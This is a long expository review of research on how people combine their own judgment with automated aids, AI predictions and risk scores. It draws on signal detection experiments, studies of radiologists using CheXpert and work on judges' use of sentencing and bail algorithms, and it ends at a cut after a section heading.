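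*Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) suggests that people may learn which response goes with which stimulus, rather than store a criterion in memory. The "criterion" would then be just the point where the responses change. Students sorted striped discs by the width or angle of the stripes. They knew the rule in advance and had to learn only where the cutoff lay. Delaying feedback by 3.5 seconds slowed their learning, but adding a pause of the same length between trials did not. If they had stored the cutoff as a number, the longer pause should also have slowed learning, because the number would have had time to drift. The evidence is fragile, though, because the effect disappears if the analysis includes the slowest learners, who were more than a quarter of the sample.

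On any of these accounts, people's answers change too little, but which account is correct affects what might help them. A user who reads a risk of 20% on a screen can compare it with a written cutoff of 10%, but a radiologist who judges an image by eye has no such number. If the radiologist has no stored criterion either, an instruction to "lower the criterion" may be hard to follow.

### A different criterion after each cue

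When an automated aid outputs "yes" or "no" before the user examines a case, it changes the probability the user should start from. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed what is now called the contingent cutoff model, in which the user applies a low criterion after a "yes" and a high one after a "no".

Suppose signals and noise are equally common, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the aid is right 93% of the time for both signals and noise. After the aid says "yes", the probability of a signal is 93%, so the best criterion for the user's own evidence is a likelihood ratio of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. After a "no", it is 0.93/0.07, or about 13.3, so the user should overrule the aid only if that evidence is at least 13.3 times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. The user's probability threshold stays at 50%, and the aid changes only how much further evidence is needed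 to reach it.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on this kind of task, gives formulas that show what a user could gain. For a user with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time alone, the ideal cutoffs lie ln(13.3)/2, or about 1.3 standard deviations, on either side of neutral. With these cutoffs, the user is right in 98.9% of the cases where the aid is right and catches 38.6% of the aid's mistakes. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.93 × 98.9% + 0.07 × 38.6%, or about 95%, compared with 84% for the user alone and 93% for the aid alone.

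Real users fall well short of this. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 people in three experiments whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. In each image, the dominant colour had a 52% chance of filling any given pixel. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, which is worse than if they had copied the aid every time.

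Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' aided sensitivity (d′) with the predictions of seven models. The table shows how far each prediction was above or below the actual d′ in the pooled data from the three experiments.

| How the user combines the two judgments | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Averages own evidence with the aid's, giving the better source more weight | +1.00 |
| Averages the two with equal weight | +0.92 |
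| Uses the ideal criterion after each cue | +0.69 |
| Answers "no" only if both would say "no" | +0.46 |
| Lets the more accurate of the two decide every case | +0.29 |
| Adopts the aid's answer 93% of the time and otherwise uses own judgment | +0.11 |
| Settles disagreements by flipping a coin | −0.27 |

A model in which people adopt the aid's answer 93% of the time predicted participants' performance most closely, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to estimate roughly how well people will perform with an aid. But participants disagreed with the aid much more often than this model allows, so they were not following that strategy. When Bartlett and McCarley estimated a separate criterion after each cue, they found that participants had moved only about half as far from neutral as they should have. By a rough calculation, participants acted as if the aid were right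 76 to 79% of the time.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing the strength of its evidence. A user with a d′ of 2 could have raised their accuracy to about 96% by using this number ideally, but participants did no better with it than without it. They may have felt that paying attention to the number took too much effort. It was also hard to interpret, since participants learned only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. A display reading "95% likely to be orange" might have worked better, but these experiments did not test one.

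### Sluggish, or deferring at random?

A user who sometimes copies the aid without thinking can produce much the same average results as one with sluggish criteria, but the two overrule the aid in different cases. The user with sluggish criteria overrules it when their own evidence is strong, while the user who defers at random is just as likely to overrule it when their evidence is weak. Bartlett and McCarley found that the two models fitted their data about equally well. They preferred the sluggish-criteria model because the random-deference model fitted only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which they thought unlikely.

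*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested the models again in two experiments. Participants judged whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise, and the readings were easier to tell apart for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between using sluggish criteria and deferring to the aid. This makes it harder to correct users by adjusting the aid's output. Exaggerating its probabilities might offset sluggish criteria, but it would not help when the user simply copies the aid's answer.

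How well people use an aid also depends on its accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. Yet people's use of the aid was closest to optimal with the 60% aid and far from optimal with the 96% aid.

A weak aid requires users to move their criteria very little. If an aid is right 60% of the time, the ideal criteria are only 0.67 and 1.5, so a user who ignores it loses almost nothing. If it is right 96% of the time, they are about 0.04 and 24. Assuming each aid is equally accurate for signals and noise, someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach 84.6% with the weaker aid and 96.7% with the stronger one. As aids improve, users who move their criteria too little miss more of the possible benefit,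 even though their results get better. A designer who sees only that a new model has raised users' accuracy could easily miss how much higher it could have been.

### Users who set the alert themselves

Some systems let users choose how strong the evidence must be before an alert goes off. Botzer and colleagues studied this choice in a simulated factory. In the first of two experiments, 72 engineering students worked with a system that measured each product and showed a red light if the reading was above a threshold and a green light if it was below. The students set the threshold and could change it after every 10 products. They then decided whether to make or discard each product using only the light.

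All the students knew whether 15% or 85% of the products in a batch were faulty. They also knew the penalties, which in some batches were 50 points for discarding a good product and 120 for making a faulty one, and in others were reversed. A third of the students received no further information. Another third saw diagnostic values for each threshold they considered: how often the system would show red for a faulty product and for an intact one. The rest saw predictive values, which already take the base rate into account: how likely a product was to be faulty after a red light and intact after a green one.

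The next table shows how far the average threshold moved when the batch changed, measured in the natural logarithm of β.

| Change | Best shift | With predictive values | With diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty products fall from 85% to 15% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| False alarms replace misses as the costlier error | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Students who saw predictive values adjusted their thresholds almost perfectly to the base rate but barely at all to the penalties. They lost the fewest points, an average of 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw diagnostic values and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. Their advantage also depended on the study's design, in which the base rate changed the best threshold about twice as much as the penalties did.

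In the second experiment, 57 students started with a batch in which 30% of products were faulty and false alarms carried the larger penalty, so the best log threshold was 1.72. The experimenters then changed either the base rate of faulty products or the penalties, and each change moved the best threshold to −0.86. Students who saw predictive values moved their average threshold from 1.3 to −1.6 when the base rate changed, which was too far, but only to 0.4 when the penalties changed. Students who saw diagnostic values moved theirs from 0.5 to −0.3 and −0.4 respectively, so they responded about equally to both changes but too little to either.

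When asked how they had chosen their thresholds, students often described a rule of thumb that ignored the penalties. They looked for a setting at which one of the displayed probabilities was about 95% and the other about 85%. For example, a student who was shown predictive values when few products were faulty might choose a threshold at which a green light was right 95% of the time and a red light a little over 80%. Botzer and colleagues suspect that the students took the 95% from their statistics courses, where 5% is the usual cutoff for significance, though no student mentioned this.

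The rule would do great harm if faults were rare and missing one had serious consequences. If one product in 1,000 were faulty, making red lights right 80% of the time would require an extremely high threshold, and the system would miss nearly every fault. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth acting on even if it is right only 2% of the time. A user who insists that alerts should usually be right cannot choose a good threshold for that system, however clearly it displays the probabilities.

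In the first experiment, the students also obeyed the light only 90 to 95% of the time. They should always have obeyed it, because it was their only information about each product. They were less likely to obey a red light when faults were uncommon, and a green light when faults were common. In doing so, they treated the base rate as a reason to doubt the light, when they should already have allowed for it in setting the threshold.

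Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate thresholds from a formula and set them automatically whenever possible. They also describe an earlier experiment, by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), in which participants moved a warning threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but performed nearly as well as people whose system set the optimal threshold automatically. If payoffs change little near the optimum, even a move in the wrong direction may do little harm.

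### What students in a laboratory cannot show

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers who took part for course credit or a few dollars. Doctors have far more practice and more at stake, so they might adjust better. But learning was also easier in the laboratory than in most jobs. Participants often found out within about a second whether they were right, and could do hundreds of trials in a single session. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient was ill, and a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. If a delay of 3.5 seconds can slow learning, professionals may find it very hard to correct a threshold from experience alone.

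The experiments also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. The base rates in Botzer's factory ranged from 15% to 85%, whereas in medical screening the disease may affect fewer than 1% of patients. Botzer and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for very low base rates.

Laboratory results also cannot show that a professional's threshold is wrong. A radiologist who sends fewer patients for further tests than an analyst thinks right may have adjusted the threshold too little, or may weigh the errors differently than the analyst does.

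In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid's answers were generated at random around the true colour rather than by a trained model, so its mistakes were unrelated to which images people found difficult. A model that reads X-rays may make more mistakes on the same blurred images that the radiologist finds difficult, and the ideal criteria of 0.075 and 13.3 would then no longer apply.

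## How people combine a prediction with what they already know

When a radiologist and a model read the same X-ray, their judgments rest partly on the same evidence, so the radiologist learns less from the model's prediction than someone who hasn't seen the image would. To combine the two judgments correctly, the radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the prediction and account for how much of it is new. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, participants gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Treating them as independent can lead to a worse decision than the radiologist would have made alone.

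### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. As in signal detection theory, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds.

In 1980 the economist David Grether put a weight on each part of this sum, to measure how people depart from Bayes' rule. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply his formula to AI advice:

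log(p/(1 − p)) = b × log(L) + d × log(q/(1 − q))

Here q is the probability the user would give without the AI, L is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, and p is the probability the user gives after seeing it. Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and uses the right L. If b is 0.5, the user treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were 2.

Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the user gives the AI too little weight relative to their own information. Automation bias means that b is larger than d. Dependence neglect is a mistake about L. The user judges the AI's prediction by how common that prediction is among ill and healthy patients in general, and doesn't account for having already seen some of the evidence behind it.

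Suppose one patient in seven has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 6 before anyone looks at the X-ray. The AI's calibrated prediction for a patient is 50%, or even odds, so its likelihood ratio is 6. For example, the AI might give that prediction to 30% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. The radiologist has studied the same X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 20%. Healthy patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to the radiologist often get high predictions from the AI too. Among patients the radiologist puts at 20%, the AI might give a 50% prediction to 45% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the right likelihood ratio for this radiologist is only 1.5.

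The correct odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. A radiologist who treats the two sources as independent and gives both full weight gets odds of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%.

### How help can do harm

If the treatment threshold is 30%, a radiologist who relies on the X-ray alone estimates a 20% chance of disease and correctly decides not to treat the patient. A radiologist who combines the X-ray with the model's prediction as if the two were independent estimates 60% and wrongly decides to treat.

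Automation neglect alone can't cause this kind of harm. If d is 1, L is right and b is between 0 and 1, the user's final probability lies between their starting probability and the correct one. With a b of 0.26, for example, the radiologist would move from 20% to 22%. Such a user changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the starting and final probabilities. The correct probability is then on the same side of the threshold as the final one, so every changed decision is an improvement. The user's only errors are decisions they should have changed but didn't.

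The guarantee fails if d is not 1. Suppose a doctor with a d of 0.88 puts a patient's risk at 8%, then sees an AI prediction that carries no information, so L is 1. Under the formula, the doctor's estimate rises to 10.4%, which is enough to treat at a threshold of 10%, even though the doctor has learned nothing. Automation bias can do harm too. With a d of 1 and a b of 2, the radiologist in the earlier example would raise their estimate from 20% to 36%, even with the right L of 1.5.

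Agarwal and colleagues prove that dependence neglect can make decisions worse for any pair of positive weights, and can even move the user's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a large opacity and puts the probability of disease at 80%. If the AI usually gives such X-rays a prediction above 90%, a prediction of 50% should lower the radiologist's estimate. But 50% is well above the base rate of one in seven, so a radiologist who considers the prediction in isolation will raise the estimate to 96%.

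### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists reported a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality.

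To study updating, researchers need to know what the same person would have said about the same patient without the AI, but people may remember a patient they have seen before. The study therefore used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, with 15 patients under each of the four combinations of information. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

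Five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai hospital determined the right answers by assessing every patient's X-ray and clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with these five experts. The experiment could not use medical records for this because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition.

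By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Given a randomly chosen ill patient and a randomly chosen healthy one, the AI assigns the ill patient the higher probability 85% of the time. The best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist does so 88% of the time, so participants could gain by using the predictions well.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved participants' probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the experts' verdicts. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between participants' estimates and the experts' verdicts by 4%. Participants also took about 4% longer with the AI than without it.

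The AI had no average effect because its gains and losses cancelled out. Participants became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle of the range. The AI also made participants more accurate when they had been unsure on their own, but less accurate when they had been confident that the condition was absent. Someone who updated correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they could ignore information that didn't help.

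Dependence neglect may explain why uncertain predictions did harm. The experts found each condition in only about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 40% looks like evidence of disease to someone who ignores what the X-ray has already shown. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, participants on average raised their probability estimates, although correct updating would have lowered them.

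### Estimating the weights

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed the right L for each radiologist and patient, but they could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray. As a stand-in for what the radiologist had noticed, they used the probabilities the radiologist had reported without the AI. They then trained a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from both those probabilities and the AI's predictions. The method assumes that the reported probabilities capture everything the radiologist's reading had in common with the AI's.

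The researchers compared three versions of Grether's formula, using data from the 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. The last column shows how badly each version fits the data.

| What the user allows for | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap between the AI's evidence and their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap in evidence about the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
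| Overlap in evidence about all the patient's conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with dependence neglect fits far better than the other two and is the only one that reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. Its weights also show automation neglect, since 0.26 is much smaller than 0.88.

Another check groups the cases by how neglecting dependence should affect a user's update. In 22.5% of cases, a user who neglected dependence would update in the wrong direction, and the AI's help moved participants' probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the experts' verdicts. In 25.1%, the user would update in the right direction without going too far, and participants' probabilities moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, the user would update in the right direction but might overshoot, and participants' probabilities moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency,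 the three effects almost cancel out, which matches the lack of an average benefit.

The two mistakes partly offset each other, as the earlier patient shows.

| How the radiologist combines 20% with the AI's prediction | Final probability | Decision at a threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 20% | Don't treat |
| Updates correctly (L = 1.5) | 27% | Don't treat |
| Neglects dependence, with full weights (L = 6) | 60% | Treat |
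| Neglects dependence, with the estimated weights (L = 6) | 32% | Treat |

For the last row, the log-odds are 0.26 × ln(6) + 0.88 × ln(0.25) = −0.754, or a probability of 32%. Giving the AI too little weight undoes most of the exaggeration, but the radiologist still treats a patient who should not be treated.

The remaining error matters only if the threshold lies between 27% and 32%. At a threshold of 10%, the radiologist would rightly treat this patient with or without the AI. At 50%, the estimated weights would lead to the right decision, while full weights would not. Participants' recommendations implied that the median radiologist thought a missed case was about twice as bad as a false positive, which puts the threshold near 33%, just above the range where the error matters.

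### How firm the estimates are

The estimate of automation neglect depends heavily on how one interprets participants' probabilities. If those probabilities are badly calibrated, the miscalibration can look like an updating problem in the formula. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided probabilities for miscalibration, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. Dependence neglect still fitted best, but automation neglect almost disappeared. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at 55% instead of 32%. Dependence neglect is therefore better supported than automation neglect, and a designer who boosted the AI's predictions to counter automation neglect could make matters worse.

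The results also depend on the standard used for comparison. The next table shows how giving participants only the AI or only the clinical history changed the average gap between their probabilities and several possible standards. Changes are in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Standard | AI predictions | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| The five experts' verdict | +0.3 | −0.9 |
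| The five experts' average probability | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| The experts' verdict, clear cases only | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants who saw the clinical history | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The AI's average effect ranges from a slight improvement to a clear deterioration, so the finding that it brought no substantial benefit is fairly robust. The claim that it was better than most radiologists is less robust, because the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them when the standard was other participants' judgments instead of the experts'.

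It is also debatable whether dependence neglect is a flaw in reasoning. Participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they saw 50 example images with its predictions. Even an ideal reasoner might not have been able to work out from this how often the same images would mislead both them and the AI, so the experiment may fail Hullman and colleagues' test for showing bias. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether participants reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. The distinction matters for training, because information about overlapping errors would help only someone who knew how to use it.

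CheXpert is also old. A stronger model that could read clinical history would give the radiologist more useful information, but it would also rely on more of the same evidence the radiologist uses. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

The estimates are averages. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin's reanalysis of the same experiment, found that radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from the AI.

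In hospital practice, radiologists may trust their own readings too much. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied cases where radiologists diagnosed a blood clot in the lung against the AI's advice. In 54% of later scans taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may still have been right, since treatment can dissolve a clot, and patients who get another scan may differ from those who don't.

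### Whether one weight is enough

Grether's formula gives the AI the same weight whether its advice confirms or contradicts the user's opinion. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this with 377 Americans who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. In each of 160 rounds, participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer.

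Grether's formula gives weights of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on participants' own opinion, which again indicates automation neglect. But participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time, mostly when the AI agreed with them. They made their largest changes when the AI contradicted an opinion they were confident in. Under the formula, confident people should change their answers least, because a given change in log-odds barely alters a probability near 0 or 1.

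A simpler rule fits better than Grether's formula. It leaves the user's probability unchanged if the AI's verdict agrees with it, and otherwise moves it 56% of the way to 50%. If a user thinks there is a 2% chance that a person is over 21 and then sees the verdict "Over 21", this rule predicts a final answer of 29%, while Grether's formula predicts 8%. Another rule, which always moves the user's probability part of the way towards a fixed value for each verdict, also fits better than Grether's formula.

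The results may not carry over to radiologists who see a probability instead of a verdict. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula to their data, it implied nearly the same decisions as Grether's. Still, one average weight can hide a user who ignores the AI in most cases and defers to it in the few where the two disagree.

Half the participants learned how often the AI said "Over 21" for people who were over 21 and for people who weren't, but this barely changed the pattern. Kovach and colleagues point out that these rates aren't enough to update correctly, because participants also needed to know how the AI performed on faces that gave them the same impression as the one they were judging.

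### When overlap outweighs the benefit

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin and colleagues, splits the effect of AI help into the value of the AI's information and a penalty for misuse. The theory treats evidence as a collection of separate cues, such as test results or features of an image. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the user already has, and the theory shows how much overlap a user can tolerate.

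In the theory's main example, the user estimates a quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The user knows how precise their own evidence and the AI's evidence are, but treats the two as independent. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the user's, using the AI always reduces the expected error. If more than half overlaps, using a weak AI increases the expected error, because double-counting the shared evidence adds more error than the new information removes.

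The next table applies the theory's formulas to a case where the user already knows two-thirds of the AI's evidence, and the user's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knows beforehand. A source's precision is the inverse of its variance. All gains and penalties are percentages of the error the user would make alone.

| AI's precision relative to the user's | Value of the AI's information | Penalty for misuse | Gain from helping the user | Gain from using the AI alone |
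|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6% | 4.5% | −1.9% | −42.9% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 13.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 11.1% |

The user does best alone when the AI is weakest, and the combination does best when the AI is as precise as the user. The strongest AI helps the user most, but it does even better alone. An ideal user with AI help would never do worse than the AI alone. If the overlap in this example were above 75%, the combination would never be best. These results are the theoretical counterpart of Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

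The overlap may also be larger than it appears. CheXpert had no access to clinical histories, but a model can sometimes infer part of a patient's history from the image. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that summaries of earlier hospital stays often contain enough information to predict the findings on a later X-ray without the image. X-ray models also performed worse among patients whose history suggested a high risk. Some of the models' apparent skill may therefore come from inferring what the doctor already knows, although those patients' X-rays may instead be harder to read.

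Giving the AI too little weight can protect a user who double-counts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust weight, which is 1 for someone who doesn't discount the AI. For users who treat the sources as independent, a weak AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust weight. That limit is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. But users with low trust also miss more of the benefit of a strong AI, so using the AI alone becomes the best choice sooner.

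In the data used to test the theory, online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. Help raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 82%, even though workers gave the AI only about 29% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone would have answered 88% correctly, compared with 85% for the workers it helped.

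Complete dependence neglect did not fit these workers' answers, but the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the data contain little information about how well people allow for it. Overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It is probably much higher when a radiologist and an AI look at the same image.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

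### When the prediction replaces other information

All these models assume that users' own information is the same whether or not they see the AI's prediction. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests this is wrong. In its experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, clinical history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable. With the AI, the pattern reversed, and radiologists who had both the predictions and the history did worst in those cases.

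Some decline in the value of clinical history is rational, because the history adds less when the AI makes the evidence from the image more precise. But the decline was about 2.6 times as large as this would justify. Radiologists stayed just as active when they had the AI, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. The decline appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists.

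Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the AI reduced the average benefit of clinical history. The two results are compatible if the harm occurs mainly in the cases where history matters most and is hidden by averaging over all cases. But the INSEAD result complicates the estimates of b and d, which rely on what radiologists said without the AI. If radiologists read less of the history when a prediction is on the screen, they know less than we would infer from those earlier answers. The loss of information would then wrongly appear in the formula as a change in weights, and advising radiologists to trust their own judgment more would not restore the missing information.

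### Professionals advised by language models

A language model's prediction can also depend on what the doctor already suspects, because the doctor can tell the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how 21 models' lists of possible diagnoses changed after they received a clinician's view of the case. All 21 put the correct diagnosis among their top three more often after expert input and less often after deliberately misleading input. Because this comparison looks at the models' lists, it doesn't show how often clinicians would have followed the bad advice.

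There is less evidence on how professionals use such advice. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), one radiologist answered exam questions with and without reference material that a language-model system had retrieved. The material substantially improved the radiologist's accuracy on one set of questions, but the gain on a second set was not statistically significant. Results from one participant can't show how other radiologists would respond, and exam questions don't test whether a doctor can combine advice with knowledge of a real patient.

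A model that repeats a doctor's suspicion can be very misleading when the disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example in which 0.1% of patients have a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if the AI flags the patient only because the doctor mentioned the disease, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent will believe it is 83%.

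## What judges, caseworkers and doctors do with risk scores

In courts and child protection agencies, people often depart from what a risk score suggests. They may be making a mistake, using information the model lacks, or weighing something the score doesn't measure. Studies of real decisions contain likely examples of all three. In one American city, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. In a Colorado county, caseworkers who saw risk scores protected children better, yet they did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

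### Lenient sentences for young offenders

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff produced a recommendation to keep the person out of prison and jail, which judges were free to ignore. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to lock up those just below, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of all recommendations to keep someone out of prison and jail.

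Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after scoring began. Judges gave longer sentences to high scorers and shorter ones to low scorers, while overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders didn't change. If the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but there is no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

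Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less culpable. After judges began receiving the scores, young offenders' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%, both relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, these relative increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

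This leniency can be correct if a judge also weighs the harm of imprisonment, though it would count as an error if only reoffending mattered. Suppose a judge considers needless imprisonment and releasing someone who reoffends equally bad for a 40-year-old, but considers needless imprisonment twice as bad for a 19-year-old. The best risk threshold for imprisonment is then 50% for the older offender and 67% for the younger one, so the judge is right to release some young people who are riskier than the older people he imprisons. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

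The sentencing data can't prove that judges choose to be lenient with young people, because judges who underestimated how often young people reoffend would make similar decisions. A preference for leniency also can't explain everything judges do. Letting the weight given to each kind of error vary with the defendant's age barely changed the number of New York bail judges who failed Rambachan's test.

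Stevenson and Doleac also found that prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison itself doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefit of better targeting. Another possible explanation is that the scores added little to what judges already knew. Even a good model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many offenders by risk.

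### Bail judges who override the algorithm

It's easier to call a decision a mistake when the law gives the decision-maker only one goal. In a large mid-Atlantic city, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges there between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

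Some judges may have done this only because they preferred a different threshold. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match it at any release rate, so the method measures how well judges rank defendants, regardless of where they set the threshold.

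To get around the selective labels problem, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

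The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The rate among those whom judges did release was 15.9%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so the rate among those they detained would be only about 9%. The margin of error is wide, but many judges seem to have been detaining the wrong people.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences between judges persisted, so luck can't easily explain them. A judge whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point higher than the algorithm's had a rate about 0.7 points higher in the second half. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background predicted performance.

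The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict judges' release decisions from the data available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests they used relevant information missing from the data. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

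After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. It is hard to attribute this to private information, because the earlier case has almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

A focus on other goals, such as preventing violent crime, doesn't explain the weaker judges' performance. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't explain the gap either, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

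Every judge in the study had the algorithm, so the study can't show whether seeing the scores helped them. It also doesn't test whether their thresholds were right. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which of them should be free to override the algorithm.

### A trial whose verdict depends on the error costs

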